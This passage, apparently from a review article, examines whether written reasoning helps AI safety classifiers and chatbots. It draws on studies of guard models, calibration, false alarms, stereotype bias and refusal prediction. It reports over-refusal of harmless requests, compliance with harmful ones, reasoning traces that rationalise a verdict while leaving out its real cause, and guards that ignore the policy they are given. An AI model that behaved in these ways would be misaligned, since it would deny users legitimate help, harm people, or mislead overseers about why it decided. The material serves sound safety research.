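| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column looks low partly because the scoring is strict. Extra training on policy decisions clearly helped, since the larger safeguard model beat the gpt-oss model it came from by almost 14 points. But every model in the table reasons before it answers, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

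OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes too much time and compute to apply to everything on a large platform. The company uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs the check after the user has received a reply. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches. According to the report, a reasoning trace may also contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

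Sreedhar and colleagues measured what reasoning traces add when the policy changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's definitions of harm and tested it on two sets of new policies. The first set overlaps with those definitions, while the second, CoSA, can contradict them, for example by allowing slurs in a game. The table gives F1 scores. The last two rows show a single model that was trained on examples with and without traces and can answer either way.

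| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Standard tests | Overlapping policies | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Full traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One-sentence traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Trained both ways, trace off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Trained both ways, trace on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

On CoSA, full traces added 6.4 points. In the model trained both ways, turning the trace on added 3.3 points, even though it made almost no difference on the standard tests. The trace may help the model override habits that conflict with the supplied policy, which may also explain DeepSeek's improvement under changing rules. The size of the gain is uncertain because the score for full traces varied by about two points between repeated runs.

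In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models on 40,000 policies with ordinary business rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and tested them on conversations governed by new rules. Half the test policies had ten or more rules. The 8B model's F1 was 73.1 with a reasoning trace and 72.5 without. In a separate experiment with a 4B model, training on labels alone gave 75.9, while adding traces and reinforcement learning gave 75.4.

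Their model was trained on thousands of policies, whereas Sreedhar and colleagues' models were trained on one fixed set of harms. Varied training may teach a model to apply the policy it is given without first reasoning about it in writing. But the two studies also tested different policies, so testing this explanation would require a direct experiment.

Reasoning can make a model worse at following a new policy. On the same test, Hoover and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-8B scored 51.1 when it answered directly and 22.0 when it wrote a reasoning trace. The model had learned to reason about conventional harms, which could easily lead it to judge that a chatbot offering a discount harms nobody and therefore breaks no rule.

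A guard that receives a policy may also ignore it. *AdaGuard* (2026) tries to prevent this by having one model write separate reasoning for each policy in the training data and another check that the reasoning relies only on that policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a guard called LPG by replacing the rule that a conversation broke with one that allowed the same behaviour. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 7.1% of cases. LPG still identified the position of the relevant rule 91 to 95% of the time, so pointing to the right rule is poor evidence that a guard has applied it. OpenAI's report has no such test for gpt-oss-safeguard, but a developer could run one by reversing a few rules.

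### Requests, replies and images

ResponseGuard applies the label-only approach to conversations with images. Na trained this 2B model on the 123,093 examples that had trained GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B version of GuardReasoner for text and images, but left out the traces. These are the F1 scores:

| What the guard judges | ResponseGuard, labels only | GuardReasoner-VL, with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, text | 79.71 | 78.83 |
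| Replies, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| All replies | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| Requests, text | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Requests, harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Requests, SPA-VL image set | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| All requests | 75.91 | 78.71 |

The label-only guard did slightly better on replies and worse on requests. This may be because a harmful reply usually contains the harm in plain words, whereas the harm in a request often depends on what the user intends to do. If so, reasoning should help most with requests. The text results give this idea little support, since the reasoning guard led by only one point and the two guards also differ in size and underlying model.

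Most of the gap on requests comes from images. Na suggests that the limit is in the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, because both guards kept theirs frozen during training. But a shared limit can't explain why one guard did better, unless its encoder was stronger. New traces changed GuardReasoner-VL's verdict on 7.8% of image cases and 2.5% of text cases, so its reasoning may affect its verdicts a little more on images. Training the same vision model with and without traces would test this.

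A label-only guard is also fast enough to check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence, and it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, typically after 7% of the text. However, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which is too many for a real service. A stricter threshold for stopping replies would reduce these false alarms but let more harmful text through. A guard that needs several seconds to write a trace would delay the reply if it checked every sentence.

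### Reasoning in hidden states

CoLaGuard learns from written reasoning traces but doesn't write any when it judges a message. It blends its internal state with an average of the most likely next tokens and uses the result as its next input, instead of a written token. It repeats this six times and then gives its verdict.

Sai and colleagues trained the model in stages on GuardReasoner's examples. It first learned to write full traces. The researchers then replaced the first written step with a hidden one, then the first two, and so on, up to six hidden steps. A final stage removed any text left in longer traces.

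The 8B version of CoLaGuard does not write out reasoning traces as GuardReasoner does, but its average macro F1 was almost identical (83.78 versus 83.77). It took 342 milliseconds per message, compared with 4,408 for GuardReasoner.

To see whether the hidden steps mattered, Sai and colleagues cut some of them from the trained model:

| Hidden steps | Macro F1 | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 ms |
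| 2 | 82.31 | 256 ms |
| 4 | 82.43 | 294 ms |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 ms |

The scores rise with the number of steps, perhaps because the extra computation helps. They could also rise because the model was trained to answer after six steps, and the last part of its training did not include stopping earlier. A model trained from the start to answer immediately might not lose three points.

Training on traces may also improve a model's answers when it doesn't write a trace. In Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with and without traces scored 84.7 on standard tests with its trace off, 1.5 points above the model trained only on labels. But Na's label-only Llama matched the version trained on traces, so any benefit is probably small or depends on the model. Sai and colleagues did not train a label-only Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples as CoLaGuard. If such a model also scored about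 83.8, neither the traces nor the hidden steps would be needed to explain CoLaGuard's accuracy.

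## Confidence and false alarms

LeanGuard caught far more harmful messages than Na's reasoning guard at a 1% false positive rate, but the two were different kinds of model. Having one model score the same messages with and without a reasoning trace is a better test of what the trace does.

### Reading a score from one word

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A developer can start the guard's answer with "classification:" and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point. If they are 0.18 and 0.72, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is:

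$$s = \frac{P(\text{Unsafe})}{P(\text{Unsafe}) + P(\text{Safe})} = \frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.18} = 0.80$$

With thinking on, the model writes its trace first, and the developer then reads the two probabilities. Whether thinking is on or off, the guard flags the message if the score is above a threshold. The table gives invented scores for four messages.

| Message | Harmful? | Thinking off | Thinking on |
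|---|---|---|---|
| "I know your street and I'm coming tonight." | Yes | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| "Nice shop. It would be a shame if it burned down." | Yes | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| "If Dan spoils one more finale I'm going to end him." | No | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| "My boss will kill me if I'm late." | No | 0.12 | 0.002 |

With thinking off, a threshold of 0.5 catches both threats but also flags the remark about Dan. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but a threshold of 0.8 misses the threat to the shopkeeper. With thinking on, any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the remark about Dan also misses the threat to the shopkeeper.

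Recall at a given false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores don't lower it by themselves. Recall drops when harmless messages get some of the highest scores, where tiny differences determine the order.

### One model in two modes

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, made this comparison at Apple with nine models. Five were ordinary chat models, prompted either to explain their reasoning first or to answer directly. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. To turn off their thinking, the researchers inserted an empty thinking section. The ninth was Llama 8B fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's examples and traces.

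The table gives weighted averages over nine safety test sets.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Recall at 1% false positives, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% |
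| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Thinking lowered recall at 1% false positives for every model. Accuracy rose for seven models, but by more than three points only for Llama 1B and the fine-tuned Llama, and it fell for two. Recall also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score, QwQ-32B's recall was 30.6% with thinking off and 16.8% with it on, about twice the 8.1% in the table.

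Out of every 100 harmful messages, the fine-tuned Llama caught about 14 with thinking on and 40 with it off. On a platform with 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless messages, either mode would also raise up to 99 false alarms, so about 12% of the flags would be correct with thinking on and 29% with it off. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the thinking model would catch 77 of the 100 harmful messages but raise about 1,500 false alarms.

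The results for the fine-tuned Llama varied widely between test sets:

| Test set | What the model judges | Accuracy, off → on | Recall at 1% false positives, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Requests | 86.7% → 92.6% | 63.0% → 27.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Requests | 66.6% → 81.4% | 42.1% → 19.0% |
| AegisSafetyTest | Requests | 87.2% → 87.5% | 53.4% → 22.4% |
| WildGuardTest | Requests | 89.2% → 90.4% | 60.2% → 23.7% |
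| WildGuardTest | Replies | 65.4% → 75.1% | 21.2% → 6.1% |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 75.0% → 77.3% | 30.7% → 8.4% |
| SafeRLHF | Replies | 66.0% → 64.5% | 13.0% → 1.9% |
| HarmBench | Replies | 83.4% → 70.9% | 21.2% → 0.0% |
| XSTest | Replies | 95.7% → 84.8% | 78.2% → 0.0% |

The gap narrows as the limit on false alarms loosens. When the fine-tuned model is allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless messages, its average recall is 46.0% with thinking on and 62.6% with it off. At a 15% limit, the two modes are within about a percentage point of each other for four of the five chat models.

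### Why the model sounds so certain

With thinking on, most of the fine-tuned Llama's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. With thinking off, many more fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Part of the explanation is that one run produces only one trace. Let x be the message, y the label and r a trace. The model's full probability for a label takes in every trace it might have written:

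$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 70% of the possible traces about the shop end by labeling the message a threat, with a score of 0.99, and the other 30% end by labeling it innocent, with a score of 0.01. The average score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but any single run reports either 0.99 or 0.01. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, and once it has written one, the probability of the final word no longer reflects that uncertainty.

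Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give a similar explanation for models that grade chatbot replies. They had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 9 and measured how widely it spread its probability over the nine scores. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation was 0.103 when GPT-4o answered directly and 0.039 when it wrote a short explanation first. The narrower spread can hide slight preferences. On safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B's choice of reply, based on its average scores, matched people's preference 80.8% of the time without an explanation and 73.0% with one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions hardly changed.

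In an experiment in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), researchers replaced a model's trace with one supporting the opposite label. The model switched labels and was still almost 100% certain. The final probability therefore reflects how clearly the trace points to a label, which can be very different from how likely the label is to be right.

Chegini and colleagues also stopped the trace after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe" to see how the score changed as the trace grew. For one harmless request in ToxicChat, the score rose from 9% to 99%. Average scores for false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%, in both chat models and fine-tuned ones.

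Some of this climb occurs because the researchers averaged only messages that ended as false alarms. The final scores of those messages had to be above 50%, though they did not have to approach 100%. Many other harmless messages must have moved the opposite way. For Llama 8B, thinking corrected 705 of 1,095 false alarms and added only 63. Thinking can therefore remove most false alarms at the ordinary threshold, but a strict threshold is harder to meet because the remaining false alarms have such high scores.

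### Three attempts to recover the lost recall

One option is to ask the model how sure it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B rate its confidence in each label from 0 to 100, and compared this rating with the probability of the label itself. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source of the score | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
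| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence is too coarse for a strict threshold. Suppose a model's highest stated confidence is 95, and it calls 2% of harmless messages unsafe with that confidence. A threshold must flag all of those messages or none of them, so if the limit on false alarms is below 2%, the guard can't flag anything. Recall was zero on five of the nine test sets with thinking off and on four with thinking on.

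Thinking made stated confidence more accurate here, but the wider evidence is mixed. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports almost perfect calibration above 60% confidence for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, while an ordinary Qwen model stated about 85% or 95% confidence for most of its answers. However, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and more so when they reasoned longer. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about statements on climate science rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget grew from zero to 384 tokens. Even good calibration does not guarantee good recall at a 1% false-positive rate, because that recall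 depends on the few harmless messages with the highest scores.

Chegini and colleagues got better results by telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With thinking on, this instruction raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. It may help because the model can apply it in its written reasoning, before it commits to a conclusion. Recall was still better overall with thinking off.

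The remaining method runs the model in both modes and averages the two scores. If the thinking score is always close to 0 or 1, it sorts messages into two groups, and the direct score determines the order within each group. In the invented example, the threat to the shopkeeper would average about 0.85 and the remark about Dan about 0.79, so a threshold could separate them again.

On the safety tests, averaging the two modes mostly kept the benefits of each and added little beyond them. Across the five chat models, recall at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 3.1 points lower than with thinking off to 1.3 points higher. Averaging was more accurate than either mode alone for three of the five models. Once the model has written a trace, getting the direct answer as well takes little extra compute.

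### An exception in checking facts

Averaging had a larger effect on CovidQA, one of six test sets that Chegini and colleagues used for hallucination detection. The model reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. A false alarm here means rejecting a supported answer.

At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers with thinking off, 70.6% with thinking on and 79.2% with the two scores averaged. Thinking helped because it left so few false alarms at the ordinary threshold, where QwQ-32B wrongly rejected only 2.4% of supported answers, that reaching 1% required only a small adjustment. On the safety tests, however, it wrongly flagged 17.3% of harmless items.

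The other two reasoning models also did much better on CovidQA with thinking on. A model comparing an answer with a source text has definite claims to check in its trace, which a vague threat does not provide. But the advantage also depended on the model. Lynx-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, caught 68.8% with thinking off and 57.4% with it on. The CovidQA results fit the title of the paper's 2025 version, which says that reasoning "can hurt" recall, better than the title Chegini and colleagues used when they published it at the EACL conference in March 2026, which says that reasoning "hurts" recall.

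### How few messages set the threshold

A limit of 1% leaves room for very few mistakes on a small test set. The published accuracy and error rates imply roughly these numbers of harmless items:

| Test set | Harmless items | False alarms allowed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 127 | 1 |
| HarmBench | 329 | 3 |
| XSTest | 368 | 3 |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 24 |

On AegisSafetyTest, the harmless request with the second-highest score sets the threshold, so recall could change a great deal if annotators mislabelled that one request. The threshold might also flag 3 or 4% of harmless requests on new data, because one false alarm in 127 gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

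The two zeros for the fine-tuned Llama deserve particular caution. They mean that at least four harmless replies in HarmBench and at least four in XSTest scored at least as high as every harmful one. A few wrong labels could have caused this, or rounding that gave many replies the same top score.

Small test sets cannot explain the overall result, though. On ToxicChat, where the limit allows 24 false alarms, thinking still cut the fine-tuned model's recall from 63.0% to 27.3%. Thinking also lowered recall for all nine models.

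### Would several traces help?

If the problem is that one run samples only one trace, one remedy is to sample several and average their scores. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses this kind of average, adding up the support for each candidate answer across independently sampled traces. With enough traces, the average score for the message about the shop would be about 0.70.

Averaging scores over several traces only helps if the traces disagree, and in trained guards they seldom do. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one, and that two traces for the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If a message's traces split 70 to 30, two of them would disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Even if every disagreement came from messages like this, they would make up only about 6% of all messages (0.025/0.42). For most other messages,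 averaging would not change the score.

Averaging scores across traces could still help if false alarms were concentrated among the messages on which traces disagree. But the fine-tuned Llama flagged 15.3% of harmless items at the ordinary threshold, so averaging would have to lower the scores of nearly all of those items to reach a 1% false-alarm rate. The sampling explanation is therefore incomplete, because although a single trace sometimes doesn't show the model's uncertainty, in other cases nearly every trace makes the same mistake.

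Experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions also suggest that reasoning makes mistakes more repeatable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and collected eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when thinking was on. For the 8B model, the chance of a match on four-option science questions rose from 65.0% to 77.1%. This measure doesn't apply directly to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", because there is only one wrong answer.

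Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset significantly beat a plain majority vote. When the 8B model gave an answer a higher probability, that answer was more likely to be right with thinking off, but less likely with thinking on. A moderation team that wants to average traces should therefore test the result at its own false positive limit before paying for the extra runs.

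### Why LeanGuard showed no accuracy gain

Thinking raised the fine-tuned Llama's accuracy by 3.7 points, whereas Na found that traces made no difference to F1. The results probably differ mainly because of how the models were trained. Na trained one Llama on traces and another on labels alone. Chegini and colleagues describe fine-tuning only one model, on examples that all contained traces. For the thinking-off results, they made this model answer immediately, which it had not been trained to do.

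| Accuracy of Llama 8B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 76.9% | 80.6% |

Fine-tuning reversed which thinking mode was more accurate, improving one and worsening the other. The model without fine-tuning and with thinking off was almost as accurate as the fine-tuned model with thinking on, so a Llama trained on labels alone might well have matched or beaten both.

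The threshold of 0.5 also made thinking look better. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The fine-tuned model's average AUROC was 0.884 with thinking off and 0.855 with it on. On OpenAI's moderation set, turning thinking off lowered accuracy by almost 15 points but raised AUROC from 0.921 to 0.950. The scores without thinking ranked the messages well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating harmful from harmless. Choosing a better threshold on some labelled messages could recover much of the lost accuracy without written reasoning.

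The two studies' results agree at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also used the same weights with thinking on and off, which makes it less likely that LeanGuard's advantage came only from being a different kind of model. Fine-tuning on traces widened the gap between the two modes, raising Llama's recall at 1% false positives by 8.2 points with thinking off and lowering it by 15.7 points with thinking on. Every trace in GuardReasoner's data argues for the label that follows, so a model trained on this data is unlikely to learn to discount its own traces.

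### Messages on which people disagree

Intermediate scores also help a platform decide which messages a person should check. When Na set aside the half of cases that the label-only ResponseGuard was least confident about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A guard that scores almost every message 0 or 1 cannot sort them this way.

A model's confidence in its answer doesn't measure how much people agree. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, a model can be certain, and correct, that the majority label is "hateful", even though the other 40% disagreed.

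*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models estimate the share of annotators who would give a text a certain label. The study used five datasets on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot replies. It compared DeepSeek-R1 models with chat models built on the same base models, and ran the chat models both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. One test used only items on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

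On these divided items, the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons, while chain-of-thought prompting helped the chat models in 70%. So written reasoning can help a model predict disagreement, but the training that produces reasoning models may weaken that ability. In a sample of cases where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave different estimates, R1 usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3 considered their different backgrounds. Longer reasoning rarely helped the reasoning models.

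The results for hate speech are less clear. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and actual shares on posts from Gab, a social network, when the prompt contained no examples.

| Posts | Chat models, direct | Chat models, chain-of-thought | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| Divided annotators | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |

The reasoning models were the most accurate on the random sample and came between the other two on divided posts. None of the averages for divided posts is good. Because the minority on these posts was always at least a third, a program that answered "half" every time would never be off by more than 0.167. That program would be useless on ordinary posts, but the comparison shows how poorly the models recognised an even split.

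Ni and colleagues also compared asking a model for the share directly with sampling ten answers and counting them. On divided items, asking directly was better in 98.3% of comparisons. Averaging traces may therefore measure how consistent a platform's model is without measuring how much people would disagree.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests why a closer reading may not settle such cases. It examined posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others merely offensive, along with the words each annotator highlighted as evidence. In 73.1% of pairs who chose different labels, both annotators highlighted substantially the same words. They noticed the same insult but disagreed about how serious it was, so a reasoning trace that correctly identifies the insult still doesn't settle how serious it is.

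Human labels can help models predict which posts will divide people. Ni and colleagues tested such predictions on the random sample from Gab. DeBERTa, a small model that they fine-tuned on thousands of posts with several human labels each, reached a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement. The best large model reached 0.46, without written reasoning.

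## Whether the written reasoning decides the outcome

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the reasoning may determine the verdict, or it may justify a verdict the model had already reached, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Reasoning that changes the verdict does not always improve it, because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A verdict can also be correct when the reasoning is post-hoc.

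A reasoning trace that determines the answer looks the same as one that doesn't, so researchers have to alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* did this by cutting traces short and adding mistakes to them. Models relied heavily on their traces for some tasks and not at all for others. Replacing the trace with a row of full stops did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why traces helped.

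### Stereotypes and harmful questions in 2022

The first large test on socially sensitive questions found that written reasoning changed many answers, mostly for the worse. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave three versions of GPT-3 questions from three stereotype benchmarks, with and without "Let's think step by step". One question said that a Mormon man and a Hindu man were talking about their families, and asked which of them had more than one wife. The right answer to every benchmark question was some form of "unknown". The researchers also wrote 200 openly harmful questions, with a model's help, and checked by hand whether each reply encouraged or discouraged the harm.

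| Model | Stereotype tests, average change in accuracy with a trace | Harmful questions where the reply discouraged the harm, direct → with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | −11 points | 19% → 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | −17.5 points | 19% → 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 points | 78% → 25% |

The average loss was 8.8 points on stereotypes and 19.4 on harmful questions, but nearly all of the second loss came from one model. The two older models already encouraged harm most of the time, so their scores had little room to fall. On the harmful questions, the written reasoning was also the reply. "Let's think step by step" is a natural way to begin a list of instructions, so the phrase may have led text-davinci-003 to start helping before assessing whether it should.

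On the stereotype questions, the model's written reasoning often led to an answer the text did not support. For example, it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and Hinduism does not, and chose the Mormon man. Shaikh and colleagues read 150 traces that had changed an acceptable answer from text-davinci-002 into a biased one, and 37% contained invented, stereotyped details about the people in the question. When the prompt also told the model to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" if information was missing, written reasoning still lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points for text-davinci-002 and about one point for text-davinci-003.

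In 2023, Turpin and co-authors studied traces that rationalise a biased answer. They added biasing features to tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that the traces reflected the biases, according to Shaikh and colleagues. In moderation, a biasing feature could be a remark in the prompt that the user thinks a post is fine. If the remark changes the verdict to "harmless" but the trace discusses only the post's friendly tone, the trace omits the real cause. Deleting such a trace might still change the answer, so a misleading trace can also affect the outcome.

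### Bias in newer models

Newer models rarely give wrong answers to questions like the one about the two husbands. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-120b on the full BBQ benchmark, which includes that question. When the text did not settle the answer, the models were wrong only 0.16 to 2.28% of the time. Usually, between 48 and 83% of those errors matched the stereotype, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

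They also used a model to label what happened in each trace. In the Qwen3 traces, the strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, meaning repeated second-guessing or returning to the same options more than three times. This doesn't establish that overthinking caused the errors, since a confusing question could produce both. Every model in the study wrote a trace, so the study has no comparison with direct answers.

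A prompt that reduces errors on ambiguous questions can also increase errors on questions the text does answer. Telling Qwen3-14B to rely only on the text and watch for bias cut its error rate on ambiguous questions from 1.30% to 0.16%. But its error rate on answerable questions rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because it answered "unknown".

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with and without a step-by-step prompt, using five open models and four sets of ambiguous questions about gender. On BBQ, the prompt raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43% to 76% for Llama 8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral 7B. QwQ, the only reasoning model, fell from 85% to 68% on questions about social and economic status, improved slightly on BBQ and did not change on StereoSet. The paper describes a consistent decline for QwQ, but its figures do not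 support this.

The largest improvement comes from a less direct test. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of words about careers and families and had them attach "Ben" or "Julia" to each one. A score of 1 means that every career word went to Ben and every family word to Julia, 0 means no preference, and −1 means the reverse. These are averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health:

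| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off → on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct → step-by-step prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, but the Claude row compares versions of the same base model, and the drop is far too large to be chance. A second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but tend to appear near bad or good things. Reasoning had no significant effect on those associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers trained into the model, and that developers did not train it to avoid bias involving words like "cause". They also raise the possibility that the reasoning models merely do better on this particular test. A model that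 detects it is pairing names with stereotypes can balance its list without treating a real person named Julia any differently.

### Unsafe answers with thinking on

Results on harmful requests tend to show the opposite. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to four sizes of Qwen3 and counted the answers that gave real help.

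| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models that shared the same base and found that average toxicity scores rose from 17.7% to 41.9% in those fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The increase for the 8B model was not statistically significant. The training changed the models' weights as well as adding a trace, so the increase cannot be attributed to the trace alone.

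Longer thinking can make a model safer. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models were safest when they skipped thinking, but that forcing them to think for longer also made them safer than their default. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on short traces or a fixed template worked about as well as training on elaborate ones, because the extra passages about what the user might have meant rarely changed the judgement. Training with no trace either failed to improve safety or damaged the model's reasoning. A brief check may therefore be useful even if a long discussion adds nothing.

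### Reading the outcome from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines when a reasoning model's decision to refuse or comply becomes settled. A classifier only has to label a request such as "How do I open a locked car without the key?", while a chatbot has to decide whether to help. A chatbot can help with a request it has recognised as harmful, or refuse a harmless one because its training made it cautious. The results therefore may not apply to guard models or moderators.

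They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and deliberately chose difficult harmful prompts because the models had almost perfect scores on standard sets. Four guard models, including WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, judged whether each final response was a refusal. These are the error rates of the four open reasoning models without any added defence:

| Model | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
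|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The first test used a probe, like the one Na trained on a guard model's internal state. Ri and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at the first token of its trace, after it had processed the whole prompt but before it had reasoned. They reduced this long list of numbers to the 100 combinations that varied most between prompts, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. They tested the probe on prompts left out of its training.

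The AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a refused prompt above an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. With a threshold, the probe was right 76 to 88% of the time, counting refusals and compliances equally. A second probe, given only the first word the model had written, did little better than chance, so the information was in the internal state rather than the opening word. Probes at earlier points in the prompt also did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply at the last few positions.

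A model may still need its written reasoning to reach an outcome that the probe can predict. A teacher can often predict which pupils will solve a long division problem, but those pupils still need to write out the working. Similarly, however predictable their success may have been, He and colleagues' reasoning models did far worse at competition mathematics without their traces. The probe may have detected the topic or difficulty of a request, which would predict the trace's conclusion without making the trace unnecessary. It was also wrong on at least 12% of cases, which may include the difficult ones where people would most want a model to reason.

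### Cutting the trace short

The second test looks for the point after which the answer stops varying. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and drew eight final responses from every shortened trace. Let q be the share of refusals among the eight responses from trace m cut at length B. They then averaged over the traces:

$$\text{continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1 - q_{m,B})\right]$$

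The term for that trace is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split four to four. Coin flips would average 0.875 rather than 1 because eight flips often split unevenly. In all four models, the variance was below 0.2 when only a fifth of the trace was left, and it fell further as more of the trace remained.

An average just under 0.2 could mean that every shortened trace leads to the same decision about 94% of the time, or that more than three quarters of them fully determine the decision and the rest leave it at even odds. These two cases would support different conclusions about hard requests.

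The formula also says nothing about differences between traces. Suppose a model writes four traces about the locked car, and the researchers cut each one at 20%:
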